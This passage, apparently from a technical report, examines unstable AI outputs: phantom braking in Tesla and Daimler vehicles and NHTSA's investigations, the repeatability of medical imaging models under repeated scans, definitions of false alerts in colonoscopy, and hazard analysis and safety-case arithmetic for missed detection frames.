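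Ranking systems by this score can reverse their order by number of errors. On nuScenes, the detector CenterPoint produced more false car tracks than an older system, AB3DMOT (40,172 against 36,239), but had a lower total FSR (39,955 metres per second against 60,242) because AB3DMOT's false objects required more braking on average.

The earlier figure of 65% to 93% of errors below the critical thresholds includes missed objects. Among false objects alone, 76% to 93% had an FSR below 1 metre a second. Most perception errors would therefore demand little of the car, but several features of the method affect these percentages:

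- If a false object disappears and returns under a new identity, it counts as two tracks. One that calls for 1 metre per second squared over 4 seconds scores 4 metres a second and is critical. Split into four one-second tracks, it scores 1 each time, and none is critical. Flicker therefore lowers the score.
- The systems reported every detection with a confidence of at least 0.1. Many vehicles would discard such weak detections, so the error counts include objects that would never reach the brakes.
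- The test for a possible collision does not know where the lanes are. In one scene it gave critical scores to a false object on the opposite side of the road and another 32 metres to the side.

FSR also does not predict how much speed a car would lose. The recorded car never brakes for the false object, so the formula calculates the braking demand in each frame as if the car had not already slowed down. The highest score was 200 metres a second, or 720 km/h. The average braking demand leaves out frames that call for no braking, while the duration includes them. If a false object is present for 10 seconds but calls for braking at 2 metres per second squared for only one second, it scores 20 metres a second, although the car would lose only about 2.

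### Two US investigations

NHTSA has investigated phantom braking in Tesla cars and Daimler trucks. The figures below come from its closing summary for the Tesla investigation, *ODI Resume* (2026), and its opening summary for the current stage of the Daimler investigation, *ODI Resume* (2025).

| | Tesla, PE22002 | Daimler Trucks, EA25006 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y, model years 2021–2022 | about 250,000 Freightliner Cascadia and Western Star 5700, model years 2017–2022 |
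| Function | cruise control, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving | automatic emergency braking |
| Reports without duplicates | about 25,900 | 347 |
| Reports per 1,000 vehicles | 37 | 1.4 |
| Typical loss of speed | 10 to 20 mph, according to complaints | 5 mph, according to Daimler |
| Reports with a crash | 0 | 24 |
| Reports with an alleged injury | 0 | 13 |
| Reports with a fatality | 0 | 1 |

Tesla drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph within 1 to 3 seconds on a fast road, with no vehicle ahead in their lane. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop or leave their lanes. Losing 15 mph in 2 seconds means braking at 3.4 metres per second squared, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop.

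Phantom braking need not cause a crash. If the driver behind brakes in the same way after a delay, the gap between the vehicles shrinks by the lost speed multiplied by the delay. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, a loss of 15 mph (6.7 metres a second) shortens the gap by 10 metres. A driver following one second behind at 30 metres a second has a 30-metre gap and avoids a collision, but a driver following at 9 metres hits the vehicle ahead. If the vehicle ahead brakes to a complete stop from 30 metres a second, the same delay shortens the gap by 45 metres.

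Some of the Daimler trucks stopped completely in their lane, according to *NHTSA*, an article in Land Line, a magazine for truck drivers. False braking can also make a truck lose control when no other vehicle is nearby. In Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates*, a driver reports that false emergency braking on a snowy Michigan highway made her truck jackknife and nearly hit the median.

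Tesla's cars did not necessarily brake falsely 27 times as often as Daimler's trucks, because car owners and trucking companies may report such events for different reasons. A trucking company may not report a brief loss of 5 mph unless it leads to damage, which would lower the number of Daimler reports and raise the share that involve a crash. Several of the injuries and the one fatality also need further investigation. Daimler's opening summary lists one incident with a fatality but gives the number of fatalities as zero, without explaining the difference.

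NHTSA closed the Tesla investigation on 29 June 2026, citing the low demonstrated hazard to drivers. It said that closing the investigation was not a finding that the cars had no safety defect, and it can act again if circumstances change. The Daimler investigation began in May 2023, and NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis in October 2025. In April 2026, the agency asked Daimler for data on individual braking events and for the company's assessment of causes and risk. NHTSA (2026) later extended the deadline for that assessment to 13 July. Land Line reported in late November 2026 that the investigation was still active.

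### What complaints reveal about the cause

Thousands of similar complaints are good evidence that Tesla's cars braked when their drivers saw no reason for it. They are weak evidence about what happened inside the system, because a driver who reports a shadow on the road cannot tell whether the detector mistook it for a vehicle.

Many Tesla complaints mentioned sunshine and shadows, which is consistent with false detections by the camera. But sunny days are common, and the summary does not compare these events with drives past similar shadows without braking. NHTSA also found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data was consistent with the company's mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. That would explain why complaints increased soon afterwards, but the timing does not show which error led to the braking.

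The number of complaints also depends on publicity. NHTSA had received 99 by the end of 2021 and 314 by 16 February 2022. Increases coincided with a recall, the start of the investigation and media reports. Tesla released two software updates aimed at unexpected braking in February and March 2022. Reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first part of 2026. The updates may well have helped, but drivers may also have stopped reporting a familiar problem or used the system less.

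The three versions of Daimler's Detroit Assurance braking system had similar failure rates, but Daimler trucks of the same models and years with another system, Wabco OnGuard, had significantly fewer claims. Since the trucks were otherwise alike, the braking system probably accounts for some of the difference, though companies that chose OnGuard may also have used different routes or reported problems less often.

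The comparison does not show which part of Detroit Assurance failed. NHTSA asked about false radar tracks (often called ghosts), misaligned sensors and radio interference from other vehicles, any of which could cause the same unexplained braking. It also asked for event data that would help to tell these causes apart: the speed at the start and end of braking, its duration and strength, and which system commanded it. An investigator would also need the sensor data or the object list from the moment of braking to distinguish a ghost from a shadow or a software error.

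Recalls can reveal causes that complaints don't. In October 2021, Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars with a test version of Full Self-Driving (recall 21V846) after false collision warnings and emergency braking. Tesla traced the problem to a communication fault between two computer chips after a software update. The fault made the networks that process the video run less consistently, and they could give false speeds for real vehicles. A software fault outside a learned model can therefore make the model's output unstable. NHTSA treated this emergency braking as separate from the cruise-control braking in PE22002, so the recall does not explain those later complaints.

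A recall in November 2026 had a different cause. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* reports that Paccar recalled more than 6,000 trucks because their radar software did not save its settings. The software reverted to a default value for the radar's position, and the truck could then treat a stationary or slow object in the left lane as relevant and brake. Paccar had received eight reports, knew of no injuries, and estimated that 0.1% of the trucks had the fault. The object was real and the error could be steady, so phantom braking is not always a sign of flicker.

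### False-activation tests in regulation

A system that brakes too readily could pass a test that checks only whether a vehicle brakes for obstacles. The US standard for emergency braking in cars and other light vehicles, amended in NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), therefore includes two false-activation tests. The vehicle drives over a steel plate like those that cover road trenches in one test, and between two parked vehicles in the other. In both, it travels at 80 km/h and must not add 0.25 g of braking (about 2.5 metres per second squared) or more.

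UN rules, which many countries outside the United States apply, also address false braking. UN Regulation No. 152, for cars and vans, requires manufacturers to design the system to avoid braking when a driver would see no impending collision. Regulation No. 131, for trucks and buses, introduced a test in which the vehicle drives at 50 km/h between two parked cars and must neither warn nor brake.

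These tests can expose a repeatable fault but not a rare one. Driving between parked vehicles could reveal that a radar assigns objects to the wrong lane, as in the Paccar recall. But if only 0.1% of trucks have the faulty setting, a test of one truck would almost certainly miss it. A short test is just as unlikely to include a shadow that causes a false detection once in many thousands of kilometres.

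The US tests also do not cover the systems in either investigation. The standard applies to vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, which excludes Daimler's heavy trucks, and a separate US rule for trucks has stalled. Tesla's cars are within the weight limit, but the complaints were about cruise control and driver assistance, while the tests apply to emergency braking.

Manufacturers do not yet have to meet the US standard. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. Small manufacturers would have until September 2032. According to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*, the proposal also clarifies how much test speeds may vary and adds procedures for checking that the system detects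 its own malfunctions.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents large carmakers, is challenging the standard in court. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* reports the group's argument that avoiding a vehicle ahead at up to 100 km/h is unrealistic and that the rule would make cars behave erratically. At that speed, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 48 metres to stop, so it must start braking at least 1.7 seconds before it would hit a stationary vehicle. At that point, the driver might still intend to steer around the vehicle, and the system has had less time to check its detection. More false braking is therefore plausible, but how much more depends on the sensors and software. NHTSA has estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year.

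## Different results from repeated medical images of the same patient

A clinician cannot tell from a single image whether a model's result is stable. Researchers check this with a test-retest design, in which they take two or more images of each patient during one visit. The patient's position, the focus, the light and the sensor noise change between images. The disease does not change within a few minutes, so any difference in the results comes from the imaging or the model.

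*Improving the repeatability of deep learning models with Monte Carlo dropout* (Lemay, Hoebel and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that scores photographs of the cervix from 0 (normal) to 1 (precancer). It gave scores of 0.01 and 0.98 to two photographs of the same precancerous cervix taken on the same day.

### Measures of repeatability

The *within-patient standard deviation*, *s*_w, measures how much a model's scores vary between images of one patient. With two images per patient, a tester can calculate it from the difference *d*ᵢ between each patient's two scores:

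*s*_w = √(Σᵢ *d*ᵢ² / (2*n*))

where *n* is the number of patients. Both scores vary, so their difference has a standard deviation of √2 × *s*_w. The *repeatability coefficient* is

RC = 1.96 × √2 × *s*_w

or about 2.77 *s*_w. If the scores follow a normal distribution, two images of an unchanged patient differ by less than this in 95% of cases.

The *limits of agreement* contain 95% of the differences between them. For normally distributed differences, they are the mean difference plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations. If the mean is zero, they equal plus and minus the repeatability coefficient. A nonzero mean suggests a systematic shift, for example if the second photograph tends to score higher. The *class-disagreement rate* is the share of patients whose images do not all receive the same class.

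Suppose a patient's scores average 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the clinic refers anyone who scores 0.50 or more. The threshold is 0.4 standard deviations above her average, so 34.5% of her images lead to a referral. The chance that two images give opposite results is 2 × 0.345 × 0.655, or 45%. The table compares her with patients further from the threshold.

| Average score | Images that lead to referral | Two images give opposite results |
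|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 34% | 45% |
| 0.45 | 16% | 27% |
| 0.40 | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| 0.30 | 0.003% | 0.006% |

The repeatability coefficient is 0.14 for all four patients. The class-disagreement rate therefore depends on both the noise and how many patients score near the threshold. A model can have a lower rate in a clinic with few borderline cases.

### Monte Carlo dropout on four tasks

Dropout is a training method that switches off a random part of a network at each step, so that the network does not depend on a few features. Engineers normally use it only during training. With Monte Carlo dropout, they also use it after training, running the same image through the network many times with different parts switched off and averaging the results. Lemay and colleagues ran each image 50 times.

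They tested the method on four tasks:

- **Knee osteoarthritis:** The models graded X-rays from 0 to 4. The second image was a mirror image of the first.
- **Cervical screening:** The models classified photographs as normal, uncertain, or precancer and cancer. Most patients had two photographs from the same session.
- **Breast density:** The models sorted mammograms into four categories. The repeated images were different standard views from one examination.
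- **Retinopathy of prematurity:** The models graded an eye disease of premature babies. The repeated images showed three areas of the retina, only one of which appeared in the training images.

Only the cervical task is strictly a test-retest study. A mirror image has the same focus and noise as the original, and two mammogram views show the breast from different angles.

For each task, Lemay and colleagues trained binary, multi-class, ordinal and regression models. Ordinal models estimate whether the disease exceeds each grade, and regression models output severity as a number. The table gives class-disagreement rates without and with Monte Carlo dropout for three of the four types.

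| Task | Binary | Multi-class | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee osteoarthritis | 5% → 2% | 25% → 10% | 19% → 14% |
| Cervical screening | 23% → 13% | 38% → 24% | 31% → 19% |
| Breast density | 22% → 19% | 54% → 45% | 39% → 40% |
| Retinopathy of prematurity | 31% → 25% | 23% → 23% | 16% → 47% |

Monte Carlo dropout lowered the disagreement rate by an average of 7 percentage points across all tasks and the three classification types. It also narrowed the limits of agreement by an average of 16 percentage points of the score range. For ordinal models, the disagreement rate fell from 37% to 28% on the cervical task, from 52% to 44% on breast density and from 31% to 29% on retinopathy. Accuracy usually rose slightly.

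Monte Carlo dropout did not consistently help regression models. On retinopathy, it nearly tripled the disagreement rate and lowered accuracy from 86% to 79%. The limits of agreement did not change, so the scores for each patient were no further apart, but more scores probably fell near a class boundary. Even the models that improved were not ready for clinical use. The three-class cervical model still assigned different classes to repeated images of 24% of patients and classified only 52% of images correctly.

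### Why repeated passes over one image help

Averaging passes over a single photograph improves agreement with another photograph of the same patient, even though it adds no information about the patient. Lemay and colleagues attribute part of this effect to how classifiers learn. Training rewards confident answers, so a model tends to output scores near 0 or 1 even for a borderline case. A slight change in the image can then move the score from one extreme to the other.

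With dropout on, each pass uses a slightly different network with its own decision boundary. Suppose 60% of passes score the first photograph near 1 and 40% score the second near 1, with the rest near 0. The averages are about 0.60 and 0.40, which are much closer together than 0.98 and 0.01, but with a threshold of 0.50 the two photographs still get opposite results. This is consistent with dropout improving the limits of agreement more than the disagreement rate. Regression models learn to output intermediate values even without dropout, which may be why they gained less from it.

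Repeatability stopped improving after about 20 passes. Averaging 20 passes cuts the standard deviation of the randomness that dropout adds to 22% of its single-pass value (1/√20). More passes cannot remove the remaining variation that comes from differences between the photographs. Training with dropout helped even when the researchers used a single ordinary pass, which would suit a clinic with limited computing power.

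A companion article, *Improving the repeatability of deep learning models with Monte Carlo dropout*, shows a knee X-ray that an expert graded 1. The ordinary model's scores for the original and its mirror image differed by 2.01 grades, compared with 0.09 for the model with Monte Carlo dropout. However, if a photograph is too blurred to show a lesion, every pass through the dropout model is likely to miss it.

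### Products and newer models

Two programs that examine photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease have given much more consistent results. US rules require manufacturers of such software to measure how much its performance varies with the user and the camera, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*. FDA (2023), the US regulator of medical devices, published the manufacturer's results for EyeArt, one of the two programs. The table shows average agreement between repeated examinations of eyes without the condition.

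| Condition | Same operator and camera | Three operators, each with their own camera |
|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Vision-threatening retinopathy | 99.5% | 93.3% |

For eyes that had the condition, agreement was 100% in all four comparisons, although the confidence interval for one extended down to 75.8%. EyeArt combines several algorithms and prompts the operator to retake poor images, and both may contribute to its consistency. For the other program, IDx-DR, Innolitics reports 99.6% agreement across operators and cameras on 240 sets of images from only 24 people, so one set differed.

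Cervical screening models have also improved. *Reproducible and clinically translatable deep neural networks for cervical screening* describes a search for a model that was both accurate and repeatable, using images of 9,462 women. It reports that the best model's results disagreed by two classes, the difference between normal and precancer, in only 0.69% of cases. This figure excludes changes between neighbouring classes.

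Some repeatability studies analyse the same image twice instead of taking a second one. In *Intrasystem Repeatability of S-Detect for Breast Ultrasound Classification With Identical Static Images*, Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial program twice on 398 stored images of breast nodules, at least four weeks apart. The program gave the same result for 98.2% of the nodules. For the other seven, the result changed from "possibly benign" to "possibly malignant", and surgery showed that two of them were cancers. Liang and colleagues attribute the changes to the software, but an operator placed the cursor on the nodule by hand each time, and small differences in its position could also have caused them. The study does not show how the program would perform if a sonographer scanned the patient again. A review of dental models, *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss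 on Intraoral Radiographs* (2026), found no study that had tested repeated X-rays.

Repeatability can also vary widely between measurements taken from the same scan. *Deep learning models for deriving optimised measures of fat and muscle mass* (2025) reports tests of 19 models on repeated MRI scans. For convolutional models, the within-patient standard deviation was 4.1% of the measured value for subcutaneous fat, 9.8% for visceral fat, 1.8% for the muscle region that made up most of the total and 23% for a much smaller muscle region. Multiplying these by 2.77 gives repeatability coefficients of about 11%, 27%, 5% and 64%, respectively.

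A high correlation can make a measurement look more precise than it is. *From Infancy to Aging* (2026) describes a model that estimates a person's age from a brain scan. Its intraclass correlation was 0.994, meaning that 99.4% of the variation in scores came from differences between people. The differences between estimates from repeated scans had a standard deviation of 1.71 years, so the limits of agreement are about ±3.4 years. The correlation is high partly because the people differed greatly in age. With the same measurement error, the correlation would be 0.86 in a group whose brain ages had a standard deviation of three years.

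### Retraining, scanners and image reconstruction

A test-retest study keeps the model and usually the scanner fixed, so it does not measure how much results change when a hospital replaces either.

**Retraining** can change results even if the training data stay the same, because training usually starts from random weights and uses the images in random order. The new copy may be just as accurate but make mistakes on different patients. Suppose two copies of a yes-or-no model are each wrong for 10% of patients, and both are wrong for 5%. They then disagree on 10% of patients. Software updates raise the same problem. On data from an earlier trial, one version of EyeArt wrongly flagged 146 of 1,068 eyes for more than mild retinopathy, and the next version wrongly flagged 148, but the number of eyes whose result changed can't be worked out from these totals.

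**Different scanners** can shift all of a model's scores. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial program on 22,673 screening mammograms from three types of machine. The program scores each examination up to 100, and a single threshold of 23 gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity overall.

| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
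|---|---|---|---|
| Median score | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Examinations flagged at a threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Cancers found at a threshold of 23 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Best threshold for this machine | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Cancers found at that threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |

Each machine scanned different women, but the gap in scores remained after Blum and colleagues adjusted for age, breast density and other factors. Separate thresholds for each machine reduced the number of flagged examinations by almost a third, but the program still missed nearly a quarter of the cancers in images from the Philips machine. The researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same data, so results on new patients could be worse. *Validation in Zambia of a cervical screening strategy including HPV genotyping* (2023) describes a team that instead retrained its model on a small set of images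 from the phone camera it planned to use.

**Image reconstruction** can introduce instability before a classifier or a radiologist receives the image. An MRI scanner does not record a picture directly. It measures *y* = *Ax*, where *x* is the image and *A* describes the measurement, and software has to recover *x* from *y*. Faster scans take fewer measurements, and a neural network *f* can fill in what is missing. Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, a study that the journal PNAS published in 2020, searched for a small change *r* to the image that makes

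‖*f*(*y* + *Ar*) − *f*(*y*)‖

as large as possible. The double bars measure the size of the difference between the two reconstructions.

Antun and colleagues tested six networks that reconstruct MRI and CT images. For several of them, a change almost invisible in the original image produced severe false structures in the reconstruction. The smallest changes were in some ways the most troubling, because a clinician could easily mistake the resulting structures for real anatomy. The same changes did not affect conventional reconstruction methods. A yes-or-no classifier must switch abruptly between answers at some point, but the instability of these networks is avoidable because, as Antun and colleagues point out, stable reconstruction methods exist.

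They also added small symbols and letters to the images to represent details such as a tumour. One CT network removed them completely, while an MRI network called Deep MRI preserved them, although it was among the least stable under tiny changes. Three networks produced worse images when given more measurements than they were trained on.

The tiny changes came from a deliberate search for the worst case, and ordinary scanner noise may rarely resemble them. Antun and colleagues accept that large statistical tests might show that such errors are infrequent. *Intra- and inter-field strength reproducibility of deep-learning based real-time cardiac MRI* (2025) provides some reassurance about one newer method, whose measurements from repeated heart scans during free breathing were about as repeatable as those from the conventional method, for which patients hold their breath.

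### How long a false alert must last to count

During a colonoscopy, detection software draws a box on the live video wherever it finds a possible polyp. A box can flash over a fold or a bubble for a few frames, and researchers have to decide whether to count it as a false alert. *Benchmarking definitions of false-positive alerts during computer-aided polyp detection in colonoscopy* (2021) reports the duration of every false alert in 62 recorded procedures. The table shows the total number of false alerts for different minimum durations.

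| Minimum duration | False alerts | Per colonoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,635 | 26.4 |
| 0.5 seconds | 137 | 2.2 |
| 1 second | 26 | 0.4 |
| 2 seconds | 3 | 0.05 |

The same software on the same videos therefore produces either 26 false alerts per procedure or one in every 20 procedures. A review, *Computer-Aided Detection False Positives in Colonoscopy*, found a similar spread in published averages, from about 0.1 to 27 per colonoscopy.

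The 2021 study proposes counting a false alert only if it lasts at least two seconds, which gives the doctor time to wash away bubbles or flatten a fold. With that minimum, it reports a specificity of 99.8%. This figure matches 1 − 3/1,635, which treats the 1,632 shorter false alerts as correct negatives, so a system with more brief false alerts would score higher. The study counted a polyp as found however briefly the software marked it. Applying the two-second minimum to polyps as well could have lowered the number found.

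The minimum duration also affects comparisons between products. In *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems*, system A produced 164 false alerts and system B produced 62, a ratio of 2.6. If only alerts longer than 0.1 seconds count, the totals are 142 and 21, a ratio of 6.8. System B produced fewer false alerts but took 1.0 seconds to mark a polyp, compared with 0.5 for system A, so it may be more likely to miss polyps that are in view only briefly.

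Counting the frames that contain false boxes avoids having to choose a minimum duration, but it doesn't measure how long each false box lasts. *A comparative study benchmarking colon polyp with computer‐aided detection (CADe) software* (2025) reports false boxes in 1.2% to 5.6% of frames, depending on the product and its settings.

### What a changed result can do to a patient

A colonoscopist can look again immediately when a box flashes, but a patient with a single negative photograph usually goes home. If her scores average 0.52 with the same standard deviation of 0.05, about a third of her photographs fall below the threshold. If the clinic takes one of those, it misses a referral that most of her photographs would support. A false referral leads to an unnecessary examination and some worry for another patient.

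Retaking images can bias the result. If a clinic repeats any positive photograph up to twice and accepts the first negative result, the patient who averages 0.52 has a 72% chance of going home without a referral (1 − 0.655³). A clinic that repeats negative photographs in the same way would refer 72% of patients who average 0.48. Retaking a blurred image is reasonable, but the operator should decide whether to retake it before seeing the model's result.

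Noise can also look like disease progression. With a repeatability coefficient of 0.14, a score could rise from 0.40 to 0.52 between two annual visits without any change in the patient. Among 1,000 unchanged patients, about 50 would show a change larger than 0.14, half of them appearing to worsen and half to improve. In the MRI study, a 20% fall in visceral fat could be measurement error, but the same fall in subcutaneous fat probably could not. A coefficient calculated from scans taken at a single visit is a minimum, because a different scanner, operator or software version a year later adds variation.

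### Averaging, an indeterminate band and repeat imaging

Averaging the scores of several images divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of images, if their errors are independent. For the patient who averages 0.48, using four photographs each time lowers the chance of opposite results from 45% to 33%, and lowering it to 5% would take 24 photographs. For a patient who averages 0.45, four photographs lower it from 27% to 4%. Photographs from one session often share the same light and camera, so the real benefit is probably smaller. Averaging does not correct an error that recurs every time, and neither does voting over a language model's sampled answers.

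An indeterminate band gives borderline patients a third result, such as "repeat the test" or "ask a specialist". A band as wide as the repeatability coefficient would run from 0.43 to 0.57. Scores from two images of an unchanged patient seldom differ by more than that width, so the chance that the patient at 0.48 gets one clear positive and one clear negative falls from 45% to about 1%. But 81% of her images fall in the band, so she will usually need another test. The edges of the band are also thresholds, so a patient who averages 0.43 would alternate between "negative" and "indeterminate", with different results from about half of all pairs of images. That is less serious than a change from negative to positive, provided the clinic follows up indeterminate results.

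A clinic could combine the two methods by taking one photograph of everyone, taking three more only if the score falls in the band, and then averaging the four scores. Most patients would need only one photograph, and the operator could not choose the most convenient result. A patient whose average is still in the band would need a different test, because more photographs from the same camera might repeat the same error.

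### Comparison with human readers

Radiologists also disagree with one another. According to *How Does ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Change the Radiologist's Approach?* (2026), two radiologists can assign different breast densities in up to 32.4% of examinations. The four-category model of Lemay and colleagues changed its density class for 45% of patients even with Monte Carlo dropout, but this does not show that it was less consistent than a radiologist. The radiologists scored the same examinations, whereas the model counted as consistent only if it gave the same answer for every separate view. A fair comparison would also give radiologists the repeated images, without telling them which ones belong to the same patient.

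Software can make doctors agree more often. In *Beyond Cancer Detection* (2025), agreement among five radiologists on breast density rose from a kappa of 0.68 to 0.82 with AI support. Part of this rise may be because they all saw the same suggestion, which would increase agreement even when the suggestion was wrong.

A consistent reader can also be wrong. In *Explainability-informed patient-disjoint evaluation of deep learning for plus disease* (2026), two ophthalmologists graded photographs for a severe sign of retinopathy of prematurity. When ten of the images appeared again, each ophthalmologist gave them the same severity grades as before. But among 18 images from eyes that a full examination had labelled as having the sign, one ophthalmologist identified it in one image and the other in none. A single photograph may not have shown enough of the disease, and grading the same photograph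 again could not have revealed this.

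## Turning instability into hazards, requirements and evidence

A doctor performing a colonoscopy can ignore a detection box that flashes for a few frames, but the same flicker in a car's detector could delay braking. Developers therefore have to work out which changes in a model's output are dangerous in their system, set limits on them, and show that the system stays within those limits.

### Guidewords for an unstable output

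Safety engineers often start with a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a method from the chemical industry. A team of specialists divides the system into functions and lists the properties of each, such as the flow through a pipe. The team then combines each property with guidewords such as "no", "more", "late" and "other than". Each combination, for example "no flow", describes a possible deviation from the design, and the team records its causes, consequences and possible remedies. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns that the results depend heavily on the team and become questionable with too many guidewords or too few.

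Researchers have adapted the guidewords for learned components. Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, analysed an underwater robot that uses a camera and a YOLO detector to find its dock. For model development, they redefined "less" and "more" to mean the amount of data, and "part of" to mean an incomplete structure, definition or setting. *The missing link* recommends another set, CV-HAZOP, which Zendel and colleagues published in 2015. CV-HAZOP applies guidewords to each step of a computer vision process to find what could disturb it.

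The usual HAZOP guidewords do not separate a brief loss from a permanent one. Qi and colleagues list two hazards from losing the robot's camera data: the current can push the robot off course during a brief loss, and the robot can run out of energy after a permanent one. They put both under "no action" and distinguish them only by cause. The table below applies HAZOP to a pedestrian detection and adds the guidewords "intermittent" and "fluctuating".

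| Guideword | Deviation | Effect on the vehicle | Hazardous if |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | The detector never reports the pedestrian | The car does not brake | She is in the car's path or about to enter it |
| late | It first reports her some time after she comes into view | The car brakes later | The remaining distance is too short |
| as well as | It also reports a pedestrian who does not exist | The car brakes without cause | Another vehicle is following closely |
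| part of | The box leaves out her legs | She seems further away, if the software judges distance by the bottom of the box | The error delays braking for too long |
| other than | It reports her as a vehicle | The software expects her to follow the lane | She is crossing the road |
| intermittent | It reports her in some frames and misses her in others | The tracker confirms her late or drops her track | The delay uses up the time left for braking |
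| fluctuating | Her position or class keeps changing | The software misjudges her speed | It needs her speed to predict that she will enter the lane |

A test on separate images can reveal the deviations "no", "as well as", "part of" and "other than". The other three appear only in a sequence.

The team also rates how serious each hazard is. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough) for SMIRK, an experimental emergency brake that runs only in a simulator. SMIRK's developers rated a missed pedestrian as very severe but easy to control, because the driver can still brake, and braking for a "ghost" as severe and very hard to control. Neither rating holds for every vehicle. The operator in Tempe was looking at her phone, and the Tesla drivers who complained of phantom braking could usually override it with the accelerator.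 SMIRK always brakes with full force, which gives a driver less time to override it.

### A time budget for missed frames

To find out how many missed frames are too many, an engineer can calculate how much time the car has for detection. Suppose a car travels at 30 metres a second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared. It needs 30²/(2 × 8), or 56 metres, to stop. If a stationary object becomes visible at 90 metres, the car can cover 34 metres before it has to be braking, which takes 1.1 seconds. The brakes need 0.3 seconds to respond, so about 0.8 seconds remain, or 8 frames at 10 a second. In general,

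frames available = *f* × ((*S* − *v*²/(2*a*)) / *v* − *L*)

where *f* is the frame rate, *S* the distance at which the object becomes visible, *v* the car's speed, *a* its braking and *L* the brake lag.

If the tracker requires three consecutive detections, the first of them must come no later than frame 6, so more than five misses at the start are hazardous. This number changes with speed, visibility, road surface and filter settings:

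| Change from the example | Frames available | Initial misses the car can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 5 |
| speed of 25 m/s | 17 | 14 |
| speed of 33 m/s | 3 | 0 |
| object visible at 75 m | 3 | 0 |
| wet road, braking at 6 m/s² | 2 | confirmation comes too late even without misses |
| five consecutive detections required | 8 | 3 |
| 0.25 seconds of computing delay | 5 | 2 |

Driving 10% faster uses up the whole allowance for misses.

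Scattered misses can be just as dangerous. If the detector finds the object in frames 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8, it misses only two of the eight frames and never two in a row. But the tracker never receives three consecutive detections, so the car does not brake in time. A limit on the longest gap would not exclude this sequence, so the engineer has to derive the limit from the tracker's rule.

### Linking missed frames to crashes

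The time budget shows which sequences are dangerous but not how often they occur. *The missing link* describes a way to calculate this for a safety case. For each hazard, the developer defines a driving scenario and the pattern of frame errors that would cause a crash in it. Then

*P*(crash) = *P*(scenario) × *P*(pattern | scenario) × *P*(crash | scenario and pattern)

and the developer has to find an upper limit for each factor. If the hazards do not overlap, their limits add up to a total for the whole perception system.

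The stopped-car example that Salvi and colleagues used in 2025 comes from *The missing link*. A car travelling at 40 km/h detects a stopped vehicle 35 metres ahead and brakes gently to stop 4 metres short of it. If the LiDAR detector then misses the vehicle in nine consecutive frames, the tracker drops it, and the car accelerates because the road seems empty. In the worst case, this happens 19.65 metres from the vehicle, when the car has slowed to about 7.9 metres a second. After accelerating for 0.48 seconds, the car is at 9.4 metres a second and needs almost all of the remaining 15.5 metres to stop, even with its hardest braking. At 10 frames a second, 0.48 seconds is five more missed frames, so 14 misses in total can cause a crash.

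The approach lasts at most 55 frames. If each frame has an independent chance *p* of a miss, the chance of at least 14 misses is

Σ C(55, *m*) *p*ᵐ (1 − *p*)⁵⁵⁻ᵐ, summed from *m* = 14 to 55

The researchers estimated *p* by testing the detector on recorded frames with a car ahead, and treated scenes with more than 10 nearby objects as a separate condition.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
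| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Frames in which the detector missed the car ahead | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on the miss rate, allowing for sampling error | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Resulting limit on the chance of 14 or more misses | 0.00115% | 0.206% |
| Upper limit on the share of scenes of this kind | 97.3% | 4.3% |

Multiplying the last two rows and adding the results gives an upper limit of about 0.01% per approach. The paper assumes one such approach every 500 metres and treats every case with 14 misses as a crash. This allows up to one crash in 10,000 approaches, or 5,000 kilometres. That is 20 times the target rate set by Vaicenavicius and colleagues, though the true rate could be much lower.

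Crowded scenes account for 89% of the limit, although the detector missed slightly fewer cars in them. Because there are only 67 crowded frames, adding the allowance for sampling error more than doubles their measured miss rate. Testing additional crowded scenes could therefore lower the limit without changing the detector.

The calculation also assumes that misses are independent. *The missing link* acknowledges that this assumption fails for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. Suppose one stopped car in 1,000 is so unusual that the detector never finds it. These cars alone would cause one crash in 1,000 approaches, ten times the calculated limit. The paper suggests a different formula for unusual cars. Whether errors are independent also depends on their cause. Rain can shift a measured position differently in each frame, while a reflective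 surface distorts it in all of them.

Salvi and colleagues built a similar safety case for a camera-based detector, with separate miss rates for conditions such as snowy city streets by day. Their limit is 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per frame, compared with 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ in *The missing link*. They counted every missed car as a crash. This assumption is cautious, but it leaves the pattern of nine plus five misses out of the calculation, so the result would be the same whether the misses were scattered or consecutive.

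### Published requirements on missed frames

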